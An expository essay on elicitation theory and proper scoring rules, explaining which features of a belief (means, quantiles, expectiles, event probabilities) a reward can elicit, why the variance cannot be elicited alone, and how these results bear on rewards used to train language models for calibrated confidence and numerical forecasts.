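# Which features of a model's beliefs a reward can elicit

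## Beliefs, reports and rewards

Elicitation is the design of rewards under which a forecaster, human or machine, does best by reporting what it believes. The subject grew out of weather forecasting. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950), who worked at the US Weather Bureau, described a forecaster who "plays the system" by announcing something other than what he thinks will happen, because it is often easier to work out which forecast will score well than to work out the weather. Brier proposed a score for probability forecasts under which a forecaster gains nothing by doing this. Economists and statisticians later used such scores to elicit people's opinions and to fit models to data.

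Developers now train language models with the same formulas. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies training in which a model answers a question, states its confidence, and receives a reward that depends on the stated confidence and on whether the answer is right. If the reward is badly chosen, the model learns to misstate its confidence for the same reason that Brier's forecaster hedged. Good rewards exist for eliciting the probability of a single event, but for some other quantities no reward works. Elicitability theory is the branch of statistics that distinguishes the two kinds of quantity.

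### The parts of the problem

A model's *belief* is its probability distribution, given what it knows, over the possible values of an outcome that somebody will later observe. In the running example, the outcome is the cost of a repair, and the model believes this will be $1,000, $3,000 or $10,000, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3.

A *feature* of a belief (also called a property or functional) is a rule that assigns a value to every belief in some class, here all distributions over the three costs. The mean is a feature, and for the repair it is 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.3 × 10 = 4.3. The median is 3, the most likely cost is 1, and the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is 14.61. The probability that the repair costs 10 is also a feature. Gneiting (2009) points out in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* that the probability of an event is the mean of a quantity that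 equals 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

The question "what will the repair cost?" has at least three honest answers, 1, 3 and 4.3, and scoring forecasters without accounting for the difference can rank them absurdly. Gneiting simulated 100,000 days of a volatile asset price and three people forecasting it. A statistician knew the process behind the prices and always gave the correct mean for the next day. An optimist said 5 every day, and a pessimist said 0.05. The statistician won easily on squared error. The pessimist came out slightly ahead on average absolute error, at 0.96 against 0.97, and the optimist won when Gneiting divided each error by the forecast. The statistician lost on the last two scores because they reward reporting features other than the mean. Gneiting recommends either telling forecasters the scoring formula beforehand or naming the feature they should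 report and scoring it with a suitable formula.

A *reward* is a number R(r, y) computed from the report r and the observed outcome y. The reporter doesn't know the outcome in advance, so it picks the report with the highest *expected reward*, which is found by multiplying the reward in each possible case by the probability of that case and adding up the results. A *loss* is a reward with its sign reversed, so reporters maximize rewards and minimize losses. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2004) uses rewards, while most recent papers use losses, according to the review *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025). The best report is the same under either convention. Multiplying the reward by a positive constant or adding an amount that depends only on the outcome doesn't change the best report either.

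A feature is *elicitable* if there is a reward whose expected value, for every belief in the class, is highest at the true value of the feature and nowhere else. *Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties* (Frongillo and Kash, 2015) gives this definition in terms of losses and explains why it includes "nowhere else". Without those words, a constant reward would elicit every feature, since it makes every report a best report. The condition must hold for every belief because a useful reward has to work when its designer does not know the belief. If the class held only the repair belief above, the reward −(r − 14.61)² would elicit its variance without using the outcome.

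### Two rewards for one probability

Take the event that the repair costs 10, and let x be 1 if that happens and 0 if not. The model believes that the event has probability q, and it reports p. Under the quadratic reward, −(p − x)², which is Brier's score with the sign reversed and up to a constant factor, the expected reward is

−[q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²] = −(p − q)² − q(1 − q).

The last term does not depend on the report p. The term before it is zero when p equals q and negative otherwise, so for any q, only an honest report maximizes the expected reward. A misreport lowers the expected reward by exactly the square of its distance from q.

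The absolute error looks like an equally sensible choice, and perhaps a more natural one. The reward is then −|p − x|, and its expected value is

−[q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p] = −q − (1 − 2q)p.

This is a straight line in p, so its highest point is at one end unless the line is flat. The best report is 0 if q is below one half and 1 if q is above it. At exactly one half, all reports do equally well. The table gives the expected rewards for the repair, where q is 0.3. It also includes the logarithmic reward, which is the natural logarithm of the probability the report gave to the actual outcome.

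| Reported probability | Quadratic | Absolute error | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.30 | −0.30 | minus infinity |
| 0.1 | −0.25 | −0.34 | −0.765 |
| 0.3 (honest) | −0.21 | −0.42 | −0.611 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.50 | −0.693 |
| 1 | −0.70 | −0.70 | minus infinity |

The absolute error penalizes each further step away from the outcome equally. A model that moves its report from 0.3 to 0 loses 0.3 if the repair turns out expensive and gains 0.3 if it does not. The second case is more than twice as likely, so the move raises the expected reward. The quadratic reward penalizes large misses disproportionately. The same move then loses 0.51 in the expensive case and gains only 0.09 in the other, which lowers the expected reward at odds of 3 to 7.

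Jolliffe and Stephenson, in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, reach the same conclusion about the absolute error, which they call the linear score. Brehmer and Gneiting (2019), in *Properization*, add that when a forecaster responds optimally to this score, it reduces to the misclassification rate, with one penalty point for each wrong guess. The report then shows only whether the belief is above or below one half, so beliefs of 0.51 and 0.99 lead to the same report. Similar rewards are still used. Tan and colleagues mention a 2026 method that rewards a language model with minus the absolute difference between its confidence and a smoothed measure of its accuracy, and they note that the method does not guarantee calibrated confidence.

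A *strictly proper scoring rule* is a reward for reporting a distribution, or the probability of an event, with an expected value that is highest only when the report matches the true distribution or probability. The quadratic and logarithmic rewards are strictly proper, but the absolute error is not. If the honest report always has the highest expected reward but other reports may tie with it, the rule is merely proper.

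### The whole distribution or one feature

Both strictly proper rewards extend from one event to a full distribution. Suppose the model must state a probability for each of the three repair costs and receives the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual cost. The honest report of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 has an expected reward of −1.089, compared with −1.099 for an even split and −1.170 for 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, which overstates the probability of the cheap repair. Frongillo and Waggoner prove in *Recent Trends in Information Elicitation* that the expected reward lost by any misreport equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and the reported distribution, a measure of difference that is never negative and is zero only when the two are the same. For outcomes on a continuous scale, forecasters often use the continuous ranked probability score, which applies the quadratic score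 to the event "the outcome is at most t" and adds up the results over every threshold t.

Once the model has honestly reported its whole distribution, anyone can compute the mean, the median or the variance from it. A reward can therefore elicit every feature indirectly, as Frongillo and Kash remark, including the variance. This guarantee covers any function of the distribution of observed outcomes, but not beliefs about things the reward does not depend on.

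A separate question is which features a reward can elicit when the model reports only the feature itself. Far fewer features qualify, and while the mean is one of them, the variance is not. The statement "the variance is not elicitable" concerns a report that consists of a single number. It sounds like either a disaster or a mistake when people confuse the two questions, as they often do.

There are practical reasons to ask for a single number. Three probabilities describe the repair belief completely, but if the cost can take any value, no short list of numbers determines its distribution unless the designer restricts the distribution's shape in advance. Gneiting cites decision making, reporting requirements and communication as reasons why users still ask for one figure. In machine learning, a model has to learn one output for each quantity it reports. A reward for one feature also doesn't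 depend on what the model reports about the rest of its belief. Suppose the model reports a full distribution, but the reward is minus the squared distance between that distribution's mean and the actual cost. Honesty is then optimal, but so is putting all the probability on 4.3, the mean of the model's belief. The rule is proper but not strictly proper, and it gives the model no incentive to report the spread truthfully.

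Most of the theory concerns the feature on its own. Brier had dealt with probabilities, and in 1971 the statistician Leonard Savage characterized the rewards that elicit a mean. In an unpublished 1985 thesis, Kent Osband studied features in general and found a condition that every elicitable feature must meet. Nicolas Lambert, David Pennock and Yoav Shoham rediscovered part of this in 2008, introduced the term "elicitable", and asked how many numbers a model must report when one is not enough. Gneiting's 2011 journal article brought these results to statisticians and drew much attention in finance because it showed that a popular measure of a bank's risk was not elicitable.

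### Two readings of "the model's belief"

The argument so far has treated the model as an agent that has its own probabilities and chooses the report with the highest expected reward under them. On this reading, q is subjective. Jolliffe and Stephenson warn against calling it the true probability of the event, since two forecasters can hold different values for the same event. A report is honest if it matches a belief the agent already has. The result also assumes that the agent cares only about expected reward, an assumption that fails easily. Frongillo and Waggoner note that in a forecasting contest where only the top scorer wins, the prize distorts the incentive even if the underlying score is strictly proper.

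An honest report can still be bad if the belief behind it is bad. The usual check is *calibration*, which means that answers given with 70% confidence, for example, are right 70% of the time. Brier ran an early version of this check on 85 rain forecasts. When forecasters had put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained half the time. The forecast probabilities rose and fell with the actual frequency of rain but were far too high.

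Calibration is a property of a series of reports and outcomes, while propriety is a property of the reward. Calibration alone is a weak requirement. Suppose that 30% of all repairs cost 10. A model that reports 0.3 every time is perfectly calibrated and has an average quadratic reward of −0.21. Suppose also that inspecting the machine more closely would sort the repairs into two equal groups, with chances of 0.1 and 0.5 of costing 10. A model that reports these chances after the inspection is also calibrated, but its average reward is −0.17. Strictly proper rewards are higher on average for the better-informed reports, whereas a calibration test cannot distinguish between the two models.

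The other reading comes from statistics and machine learning. Training adjusts the model to maximize its average reward on a body of data, and "belief" means the distribution of outcomes in that data given the input, for example the share of repairs costing 10 among machines with a certain fault. This reading doesn't require the model to have held a belief before training. Finocchiaro and Frongillo connect the two readings in *Convex Elicitation of Continuous Real Properties* when they say that the agent of the theory becomes, in machine learning, an algorithm that minimizes error on its training data. The same mathematics applies to both. Waghmare and Ziegel prove that a scoring rule is strictly proper exactly when, for every possible relation between inputs and outcomes, the correct conditional distribution alone has the best average score.

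The two readings coincide when the probabilities that the model acts on are the conditional frequencies in the data. Training achieves this only if the data are plentiful, the optimization succeeds, and the model is flexible enough to represent the right answer. The last condition can fail even in textbook cases. In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) give an example using logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to yes-or-no data. The "no" cases are spread evenly between −3 and 1, and the "yes" cases evenly between −1 and 3, so the right probability is 0 on the left, exactly 0.5 in the overlap, and 1 on the right. A smooth curve cannot follow those steps, and the curve with the best logarithmic score is badly calibrated. Logistic regression can also produce a flat line at 0.5, which is perfectly calibrated but has a worse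 score.

Under any strictly proper reward, a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no relabeling of its outputs would improve its average score. For example, if the answers that a model gives with confidence 0.7 are right only 60% of the time, replacing every stated 0.7 with 0.6 raises the average quadratic reward on those answers by 0.01. A large neural network can learn most simple relabelings with a little extra computation, so by the end of training it should already have learned the ones that improve its score. Błasiok and colleagues offer this as a heuristic explanation of why many modern networks are well calibrated. It also explains why earlier image classifiers were overconfident on new images. They fitted small training sets almost perfectly, so relabeling could not improve their scores on the training data, even though it would have improved them considerably on new images.

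## Features that one number can report honestly: means, quantiles and expectiles

Even with perfect training, a model that reports a single number learns to report whichever feature the reward elicits. Statisticians have identified every reward that elicits a mean, a quantile or an expectile. Their proofs use the expected reward as a function of the report r. Raising r increases the expected reward while the slope of this function is positive, so the best report is where the slope changes from positive to negative.

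### Means and event probabilities

Under the reward −(r − y)², the slope of the expected reward is −2(r − m), where m is the mean of the belief. The slope is positive when r is below the mean and negative when r is above it, so the best report is the mean. For the repair that costs 1, 3 or 10 thousand dollars with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the expected reward is −(r − 4.3)² − 14.61, which is highest at r = 4.3.

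Squared error belongs to a large family. Take any strictly convex function φ, that is, a curve that bends upward everywhere, and pay the reward

φ(r) + φ′(r)(y − r).

As a function of y, this is the straight line that touches the curve at r, so its expected value is its height at the mean, m. A tangent to such a curve lies below it except where the two touch, so the line is highest at m when the model reports r = m. Brehmer (2017) writes out the algebra in *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management*. The corresponding loss, φ(y) − φ(r) − φ′(r)(y − r), is called a Bregman function, and Savage proved that under mild smoothness conditions no other losses elicit the mean. Squared error comes from φ(t) = t² and is the only member of the family, up to a constant factor, that depends only on the difference between report and outcome.

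For positive outcomes, φ(t) = −log t gives the loss y/r − log(y/r) − 1, which depends only on the ratio of outcome to report. Reporting the mean, 4.3, also minimizes this loss in expectation, but the loss penalizes errors differently. Reporting 2.15, half the mean, raises the expected squared error by 4.6, while reporting 8.6, twice the mean, raises it by 18.5. Under the ratio loss the increases are 0.31 and 0.19, so reporting half the mean is now the worse mistake. A designer who knows which errors do more damage can choose φ to penalize them more, and honest reports will still be optimal.

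Squared error also fails when the outcome has a finite mean but infinite variance, because every report then has infinite expected loss. Gneiting avoids this with φ(t) = t²/(1 + |t|), which grows more slowly than t² and works whenever the mean exists.

An event's probability is also a mean, the mean of the 0-or-1 outcome x, so the same family supplies the strictly proper rewards for it. Choosing φ(t) = t² gives the quadratic reward, and φ(t) = t log t + (1 − t) log(1 − t) gives the logarithmic one, x log r + (1 − x) log(1 − r). *Rectifying Regression in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that the logarithmic reward elicits the mean of any quantity x between 0 and 1. If we divide the repair costs by 10, for instance, the best report is their mean, 0.43.

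That paper deals with models that estimate the average future reward of each action and then take the action with the highest estimate. It advises against training the estimates on absolute error, because that elicits the median. For example, suppose replacing the machine would cost 3.5. The median repair cost is 3, so a model that compares medians will choose the repair, even though it costs 4.3 on average.

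A reward can elicit the mean of any fixed function of the outcome in the same way. For example, the reward −(r − y²)² elicits the mean of the squared cost, which is 33.1 for the repair. This method doesn't work for the variance, which is the mean of (y − m)², because the designer doesn't know m and so can't fix the function in advance.

### Weights, ratios and conditional questions

Multiplying a reward by a weight that depends on the outcome changes the feature it elicits. Gneiting proves that the best report under the weighted reward is the original feature, computed from the belief you get by multiplying each outcome's probability by its weight and rescaling the results to add up to 1.

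Weighted squared error elicits a ratio of two means. Suppose the outcome records the cost c of a repair and the hours h it took, and the reward for a report r is −h(r − c/h)². The slope of the expected reward in r is zero when r times the mean of h equals the mean of c, so the best report is mean cost divided by mean hours. This is the right figure for someone who will pay for many repairs by the hour, and it generally differs from the mean of c/h. Replacing the squared error with another Bregman function gives the other rewards that elicit this ratio.

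Weighting the reward by 1 when a condition holds and by 0 otherwise makes it a reward for answering a conditional question. If the reward is −(r − y)² when the repair costs more than 1 and 0 otherwise, the best report is the mean cost given that the cheap repair has failed, (0.3 × 3 + 0.3 × 10)/0.6 = 6.5. The honest report has a higher expected reward than any other as long as the model gives the condition a positive probability.

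### Quantiles

The α-quantile is the value that the outcome falls at or below with probability α, and the median is the 0.5-quantile. A reward can elicit the α-quantile by imposing a penalty of α for each unit by which the outcome exceeds the model's report and 1 − α for each unit by which the outcome falls below it. This penalty is called the *pinball loss*. A manager setting aside money for a repair faces this loss with α = 0.9 if each missing dollar does nine times as much harm as each unused one.

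Let F(r) be the probability that the outcome is at most r, and suppose the model raises its report by one small unit. With probability F(r) the increase costs 1 − α, and otherwise it saves α. The expected loss changes by

F(r)(1 − α) − (1 − F(r))α = F(r) − α.

Raising the report r therefore lowers the expected loss until F(r) reaches α. For the repair, F is 0.4 between 1 and 3, 0.7 between 3 and 10, and 1 from 10 onward. The model should therefore report 3 at α = 0.5 and 10 at α = 0.9. At α = 0.9, the expected pinball loss is 1.97 for a report of 3, 0.57 for 10 and 0.77 for 12.

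At α = 0.7, every report from 3 to 10 has the same expected loss, 1.71. All of these values count as 0.7-quantiles, so no false report ties with a true one, but there is no longer a single best report. With continuous outcomes, this happens only if the belief gives zero probability to a range of values with possible outcomes on both sides.

The full family for quantiles consists of the losses

(1[y ≤ r] − α)(g(r) − g(y)),

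where 1[y ≤ r] equals 1 if the outcome is at most the report and 0 otherwise, and g is any strictly increasing function. Gneiting calls these losses generalized piecewise linear. The pinball loss uses g(t) = t. Other choices work because an increasing function leaves the order of the outcomes alone: the median of the logarithm of the cost is the logarithm of the median cost. If g is bounded, the expected loss is finite for every belief, even one without a finite mean.

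Such a transformation doesn't preserve means. Developers often put quantities that span several orders of magnitude on a logarithmic scale before training. With squared error on that scale, the best report for the repair, converted back into thousands of dollars, is 2.77 instead of the mean, 4.3. With absolute error, the best report is still the median, 3.

### Expectiles

An expectile keeps the unequal weights of the pinball loss but squares the misses. The loss is τ(y − r)² when the outcome is above the report and (1 − τ)(r − y)² when it is below. Setting the slope of the expected loss to zero gives a balance equation, in which E stands for the expected value:

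(1 − τ) E[max(r − Y, 0)] = τ E[max(Y − r, 0)].

The expected value on the left is the average amount by which the outcome falls below the report, counting zero when it doesn't, and the one on the right is the average amount by which it rises above. With τ = 0.5 they must be equal, and the solution is the mean. With τ = 0.9, the average amount below must be nine times the average amount above. For the repair, the solution lies between 3 and 10:

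0.1 × [0.4(r − 1) + 0.3(r − 3)] = 0.9 × 0.3(10 − r).

This gives r = 2.83/0.34, or about 8.32. On average, the outcome then falls below the report by 4.53 and exceeds it by 0.503.

Quantiles depend on how often the outcome exceeds the report, while expectiles depend on both how often and by how much. If the most expensive repair cost 20 instead of 10, the median would stay at 3, but every expectile would rise. All the losses for expectiles have the same form as the one above, with some Bregman function in place of the squared miss.

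*Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) uses an investment problem to give expectiles the intuitive meaning that people have complained they lack. Suppose an investor can buy, at a fixed price, a claim that pays 1, 3 or 10 with the repair's probabilities. Without taxes, buying is worthwhile at any price below the mean, 4.3. If the state taxes profits at 50% and allows no deduction for losses, the highest acceptable price is the expectile with τ = 1/3, which is 3.29. Expectiles have also attracted interest as measures of financial risk, partly because of such asymmetries.

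### A recipe for rewards

An *identification function* V(r, y) takes a report r and an outcome y, and its expected value is zero exactly when the report equals the feature. For the mean m, it is r − y, whose expected value is r − m. The table lists identification functions for other features, with the values for the repair.

| Feature | Identification function | Value for the repair |
|---|---|---|
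| Mean | r − y | 4.3 |
| Probability of an event | r − x | 0.3 (cost is 10) |
| Mean of a(y) divided by mean of b(y) | r b(y) − a(y) | 7.70 (for a = y², b = y) |
| α-quantile | 1[y ≤ r] − α | 3 (α = 0.5), 10 (α = 0.9) |
| τ-expectile | (1 − τ)(r − y) if y ≤ r, τ(r − y) if y > r | 8.32 (τ = 0.9) |

All of these functions are also oriented, meaning that their expected value is negative when the report is too low and positive when it is too high. For a quantile, the expected value can jump past zero when single outcomes have positive probability. In the repair example at α = 0.9, it jumps from −0.2 to +0.1 at a report of 10, and the change of sign still identifies 10 as the right report.

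*Elicitation and Identification of Properties* (Steinwart, Pasin and colleagues, 2014) shows how to turn an oriented identification function V into a reward. The reward is the negative of the integral of V(s, y)w(s) over s, from a fixed starting point to the report r, where w(s) is a positive weight chosen for each possible report s. For the mean with w(s) = 1, this gives −(r − y)²/2 plus a term that depends only on the outcome y. With w(s) = 1/s², it gives −(log r + y/r) plus another such term, which is the ratio loss with its sign reversed.

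The proof compares two reports, a and b, where b is higher. The expected reward for b minus that for a is the negative of the integral, from a to b, of w(s) times the expected value of V(s, Y). If both reports are too low, that expected value is negative between them, so the higher report earns more in expectation. If both are too high, it is positive, so the lower report does.

Osband's argument, which Gneiting reproduces, shows that smooth rewards for such a feature cannot arise in any other way. If a belief allows only two outcomes, a and b, and its true feature value is r, then the expected slope of the reward and the expected value of V are both zero at the report r. Both expectations use the same two probabilities, so the slope of the reward must be the same multiple of V at a as at b. This holds for every pair of outcomes, so the multiple depends only on r, and its negative is the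 weight w(r).

Ehm and colleagues interpret the weight using a buyer who can purchase something worth y at a price s and does so if the report is above s. Compared with perfect hindsight, the buyer loses |y − s| if the price lies between the report and the outcome, and nothing otherwise. Every loss for the mean is a sum of these losses over all prices, weighted by w(s). Squared error weights all prices equally, while the ratio loss puts more weight on low prices and so penalizes underestimates heavily. For event probabilities, the quadratic reward weights all thresholds between 0 and 1 equally. The logarithmic reward has the weight 1/(s(1 − s)), which is about 25 times as large at 0.01 as at 0.5, so it suits decisions that depend on small probabilities.

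### Rewards for getting closer

Elicitability guarantees only that the true value has a higher expected reward than any other report. It doesn't determine which of two false reports has the higher expected reward, as Fissler and Ziegel (2017) note in *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions*. A reward is *order-sensitive* if, for any two reports on the same side of the true value, the one further from it has the lower expected reward. The proof of the recipe shows that the rewards it produces are order-sensitive. More generally, if a single-number feature changes continuously as one belief blends into another, every reward that elicits it is order-sensitive. Fissler and Ziegel show that under weak conditions the expected reward then has only one local peak, at the true value.

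Training usually changes a model's reports a little at a time and keeps the changes that raise its average reward. Under an order-sensitive reward, every small step toward the true value raises that average, so no false report is a local maximum where training could get stuck.

The reward could instead be 1 if the report is within 0.5 of the actual repair cost and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is then 0.4 for reports within 0.5 of 1, 0.3 for reports within 0.5 of 3 or 10, and zero everywhere else. A model that starts at 6 gets no reward, and small changes to its report give it nothing to learn from. A model that starts at 10 can't raise its expected reward through small changes either. If the designer widens the tolerance to 1.5, the best reports lie between 1.5 and 2.5, because they are close enough to both cheap repairs to earn the reward 70% of the time, even though the model assigns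 zero probability to any cost in that range.

Order sensitivity has two limits. First, it doesn't rank reports on opposite sides of the truth. Squared error and the ratio loss both elicit 4.3, but squared error favors 2.15 over 8.6, while the ratio loss favors 8.6. Second, it concerns expected rewards, whereas training uses rewards from individual outcomes. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) illustrates this with a fair coin. Under the quadratic reward, an honest report of 0.5 always earns −0.25. A report of 0.9 for heads earns −0.01 if the coin lands heads and −0.81 if it lands tails, so it beats the honest report half the time even though its average reward is lower, at −0.41. Training has to average over many questions before honest reports show an advantage.

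Developers do train on such outcomes despite the noise. *AlphaBet* (2026) describes language-model agents that forecast events, and mainly uses the negative Brier score as the reward. It adds a penalty for badly formatted answers and proves that the penalty doesn't change the best forecasts, assuming a model can format its answer properly whatever probability it reports.

### What a "best estimate" leaves open

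The table shows which answer does best under each of six common ways of scoring a "best estimate" of the repair cost.

| How the answer is scored | Best report |
|---|---|
| Right or wrong, exact match | 1 |
| Absolute error divided by the outcome | 1 |
| Absolute error | 3 |
| Squared error | 4.3 |
| Squared error divided by the square of the report | 7.70 |
| Absolute error divided by the report | 10 |

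The reports differ by a factor of ten even though the belief is the same in every row. Gneiting's rule for weights explains the second and last rows. Dividing the absolute error by the outcome gives the three costs weights of 1, 1/3 and 1/10, so the cheapest repair holds more than half of the reweighted probability and is the median. Dividing by the report amounts to weighting each outcome by its size, which moves the median to the most expensive repair.

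Gneiting tested the same point on the simulated asset prices, where the well-informed statistician had scored worse than a pessimist and an optimist. He added a forecaster who has the statistician's knowledge but also knows in advance which score will be used. This forecaster reports the mean under squared error, 0.455 times the mean under absolute error, and 2.366 times the mean when the score divides the error by the report. Its average absolute error is 0.86, lower than that of any of the other three. When the score divides the error by the outcome, which can be almost zero, the best policy is to report a tiny positive number every day.

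Businesses often use that last score, the absolute percentage error. In three of the four surveys Gneiting cites, it was the most popular measure, used by 44% to 52% of respondents. It favors severe underestimates, which are undesirable in forecasts of demand or costs. Gneiting also mentions that the US Census Bureau planned to judge its population estimates by both squared error and absolute percentage error. Where the Bureau is uncertain, no single estimate can be best under both, so its statisticians would need to be told which feature to report.

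### Models trained on numerical questions

When the model can be nearly certain of the answer, it hardly matters whether a reward elicits the mean, the median or the most likely value, because the three then coincide. *MedCalc-Eval and MedCalc-Env* (2025) trains language models on medical calculations and, on formula-based tasks, gives a reward of 1 for an answer within 1% of the correct value and 0 otherwise. This reward does no harm for a dosage formula, which has one correct result. On a forecast, it would teach the model to report the number it thinks most likely to fall within 1% of the outcome, rather than its mean or median.

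Language models have a similar tendency even before anyone adds a numerical reward. They write numbers as text, and *RELISH* (2026) describes the usual method as taking the most probable string and converting it to a number. A model with the repair belief would answer 1. *TRACT* (2025) notes that this procedure implicitly minimizes the number of answers that are not exactly right, so if the answer was 4, a guess of 3 counts as no better than 300. *Regression-aware Inference with LLMs* (2024) proposes choosing the answer to suit the score, using the mean of the model's distribution for squared error and the median for absolute error.

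*Decoding-based Regression* (2025) warns that a model may give a tiny probability to an absurdly large number, and one such sample can badly distort an average. The median is much less sensitive to these outliers. A better summary statistic doesn't correct a poor distribution, which is why *TRACT* builds on work that trains the model directly on the squared error of its mean prediction.

There is some evidence that models represent several of these features at once. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) gave the open model Llama 2 series of numbers and drew 100 continuations of each. They trained small networks on the model's internal activations, taken before it had written a digit, to predict the mean and median of these samples and the model's default answer. On series between −1 and 1, the mean squared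 error was 0.006 for both the mean and the median, and 0.015 for the default answer. They also recovered quantiles at seven levels by training with the pinball loss. The networks were trained on the model's own samples, so the quantiles they learned are those of the model's outputs, which may differ from those of the actual outcomes.

A study of transit delays shows how a reward can affect forecasts. In *Do Math-Reasoning LLMs Help Predict the Impact of Public Transit Events?*, Fang, Zha and Di (2025) trained language models to predict from service alerts how long incidents in New York would last. The durations have a median of 13 minutes and a mean of 42.6, because a few incidents last many hours. The reward was highest for an exact answer and fell to zero when the error reached a set tolerance, for example 10 minutes. The table compares the run whose predictions were most often within five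 minutes of the actual duration, the best conventional regression, and a constant forecast of the average duration.

| Forecast | Within 5 minutes | Mean absolute error (minutes) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, tolerance reward | 47% | 39.9 | 19,443 |
| Best conventional regression | 35% | 30.9 | 13,174 |
| Constant average | 3% | 50.6 | 17,631 |

The language model scores best on the measure closest to its reward, but its squared error is higher than that of a constant forecast. The theory predicts this because a tolerance reward favors forecasts near the most common durations and gives the model almost no reason to allow for the rare long ones. A passenger deciding whether to wait may prefer such a forecast, while an agency that budgets for replacement buses needs the mean.

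The comparison is not a clean test of the reward, however, because the regressions differ from the language model in many other ways. Even a reward that elicits the right feature has to give the model a signal it can learn from. When Fang and colleagues replaced the tolerance reward with minus the absolute error in a similar run, the absolute error rose by 2.3% when it should have fallen. They had warned that unbounded rewards make this kind of training unstable when a few outcomes are huge. An all-or-nothing version of the tolerance reward gave about a tenth fewer answers within five minutes than the graded version, even though that was the result it rewarded. Adding typical durations for each type of incident to the prompt had a larger effect than switching to the absolute-error reward. It cut the squared error by 17%, but fewer answers were within five minutes.

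## Why no reward elicits the variance alone

The recipe for building rewards does not work for the variance because the designer would need to know the mean of the model's belief beforehand. The condition that Osband found in 1985, which can be applied without examining any particular reward, shows that no reward can avoid this problem.

### Osband's condition

Write R(r; p) for the expected reward of a report r under a belief p. A *mixture* of two beliefs p and q gives every outcome λ times its probability under p plus 1 − λ times its probability under q. A model holds such a belief when it doesn't know which of two situations it is in and gives the first one probability λ. The expected reward is a sum of rewards multiplied by probabilities, so

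R(r; λp + (1 − λ)q) = λR(r; p) + (1 − λ)R(r; q).

Suppose that r is the only best report under both p and q. Any other report has a lower expected reward under each belief, so it also has a lower weighted average, and r is the only best report under any mixture of the two. If a reward elicits a feature, then mixing two beliefs with the same feature value must produce a belief with that value. The *level set*, which contains all beliefs that share one value of the feature, must therefore be convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its members stays inside it. This holds for any reward, so a single pair of beliefs that violates the condition is enough to show that no reward elicits the feature.

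In the repair example, each belief is a point in a triangle. Each corner represents certainty about one of the costs, and the mixtures of two beliefs lie on the line between them. The beliefs with mean 4.3 form a straight segment across the triangle, from probabilities of 0.63 and 0.37 on costs of 1 and 10 to probabilities of 0.81 and 0.19 on costs of 3 and 10. The mean therefore passes the test. Quantiles also pass, because if two beliefs both put probability α at or below some value, so does every mixture of them.

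Statisticians still use this test on new features. *Lambda-quantiles under the microscope* (2026) applies it to a generalized quantile, the point r where the probability of an outcome at or below r reaches a level Λ(r) that varies with r. If Λ decreases as r grows, the feature always passes. The probability rises with r while Λ falls, so the two cross only once, and if two beliefs cross Λ at the same point, any mixture of them crosses it there too. For other choices of Λ, the feature can fail.

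### The variance fails

A model that is certain the outcome will be 0 should report a variance of 0, and so should a model that is certain it will be 2. A model that gives each of these outcomes probability one half has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1. If a reward makes 0 the only best report in both certain cases, it also makes 0 the only best report in the uncertain case, where the correct report is 1. Any reward that favors 1 over 0 in the uncertain case must therefore also favor 1 over 0 in at least one of the certain cases, where the correct report is 0.

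Brehmer derives the general formula. If two beliefs have variances v₁ and v₂ and means m₁ and m₂, the variance of their mixture is

λv₁ + (1 − λ)v₂ + λ(1 − λ)(m₁ − m₂)².

The last term comes from the difference between the two means, and it is positive whenever they are unequal. For example, the repair belief has a variance of 14.61, and raising every cost by 2 leaves that variance unchanged. An even mixture of the original belief and the raised one has a variance of 15.61.

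The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so it has the same level sets, and no reward elicits it alone. The same is true of the squared mean, because certainty of −1 and certainty of 1 both have a squared mean of 1, while their even mixture has a squared mean of 0. But we can elicit the mean and then square it, as Frongillo and Kash point out. So a feature that no reward elicits alone can still be computable from a single honest report.

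The proof also assumes that the reward depends on only one outcome. If the designer can observe two outcomes, y₁ and y₂, that are independent and have the same distribution under the model's belief, the mean of half their squared difference is the variance. The reward −(r − (y₁ − y₂)²/2)² then elicits the variance. The proof doesn't cover this reward because the probability of a pair of outcomes is a product of two probabilities, so the expected reward is no longer linear in the belief about one outcome. Without independence, this reward can fail to elicit the variance. If the model thinks that both outcomes will be 0 or both will be 2, each with probability one half, the difference is always 0 and the best report is 0, although each outcome has a variance of 1.

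### Which beliefs the designer allows

A designer might hope to exclude the peculiar beliefs in these counterexamples by assuming that all beliefs are normal (bell-shaped) distributions. A mixture of two normal distributions with different means is not normal, so this class does not contain the mixture used in the counterexample for the variance. Osband's condition, as stated for two beliefs, therefore does not settle whether a reward can elicit the variance alone within this class.

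Averaging infinitely many normal distributions restores the contradiction. Take all normal beliefs with a standard deviation of 3, and average them over means that are normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 4. The variances add up, so the average is a normal belief with a variance of 9 + 16 = 25. A reward that elicited the variance would make 9 the only best report under each of the original beliefs. The expected reward under the average belief is the average of the expected rewards under the original beliefs, so 9 would also be the only best report under the average belief. But because the average belief is normal too, the reward would have to make its variance, 25, the only best report.

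More generally, no reward elicits a feature if some mixture of beliefs from one level set equals a mixture of beliefs from another. *Multi-Observation Elicitation* (2017) uses this rule for rewards based on several outcomes, where the relevant class of beliefs is not convex. The mixtures need not belong to the class, because the expected rewards of the beliefs in a mixture determine the mixture's expected reward.

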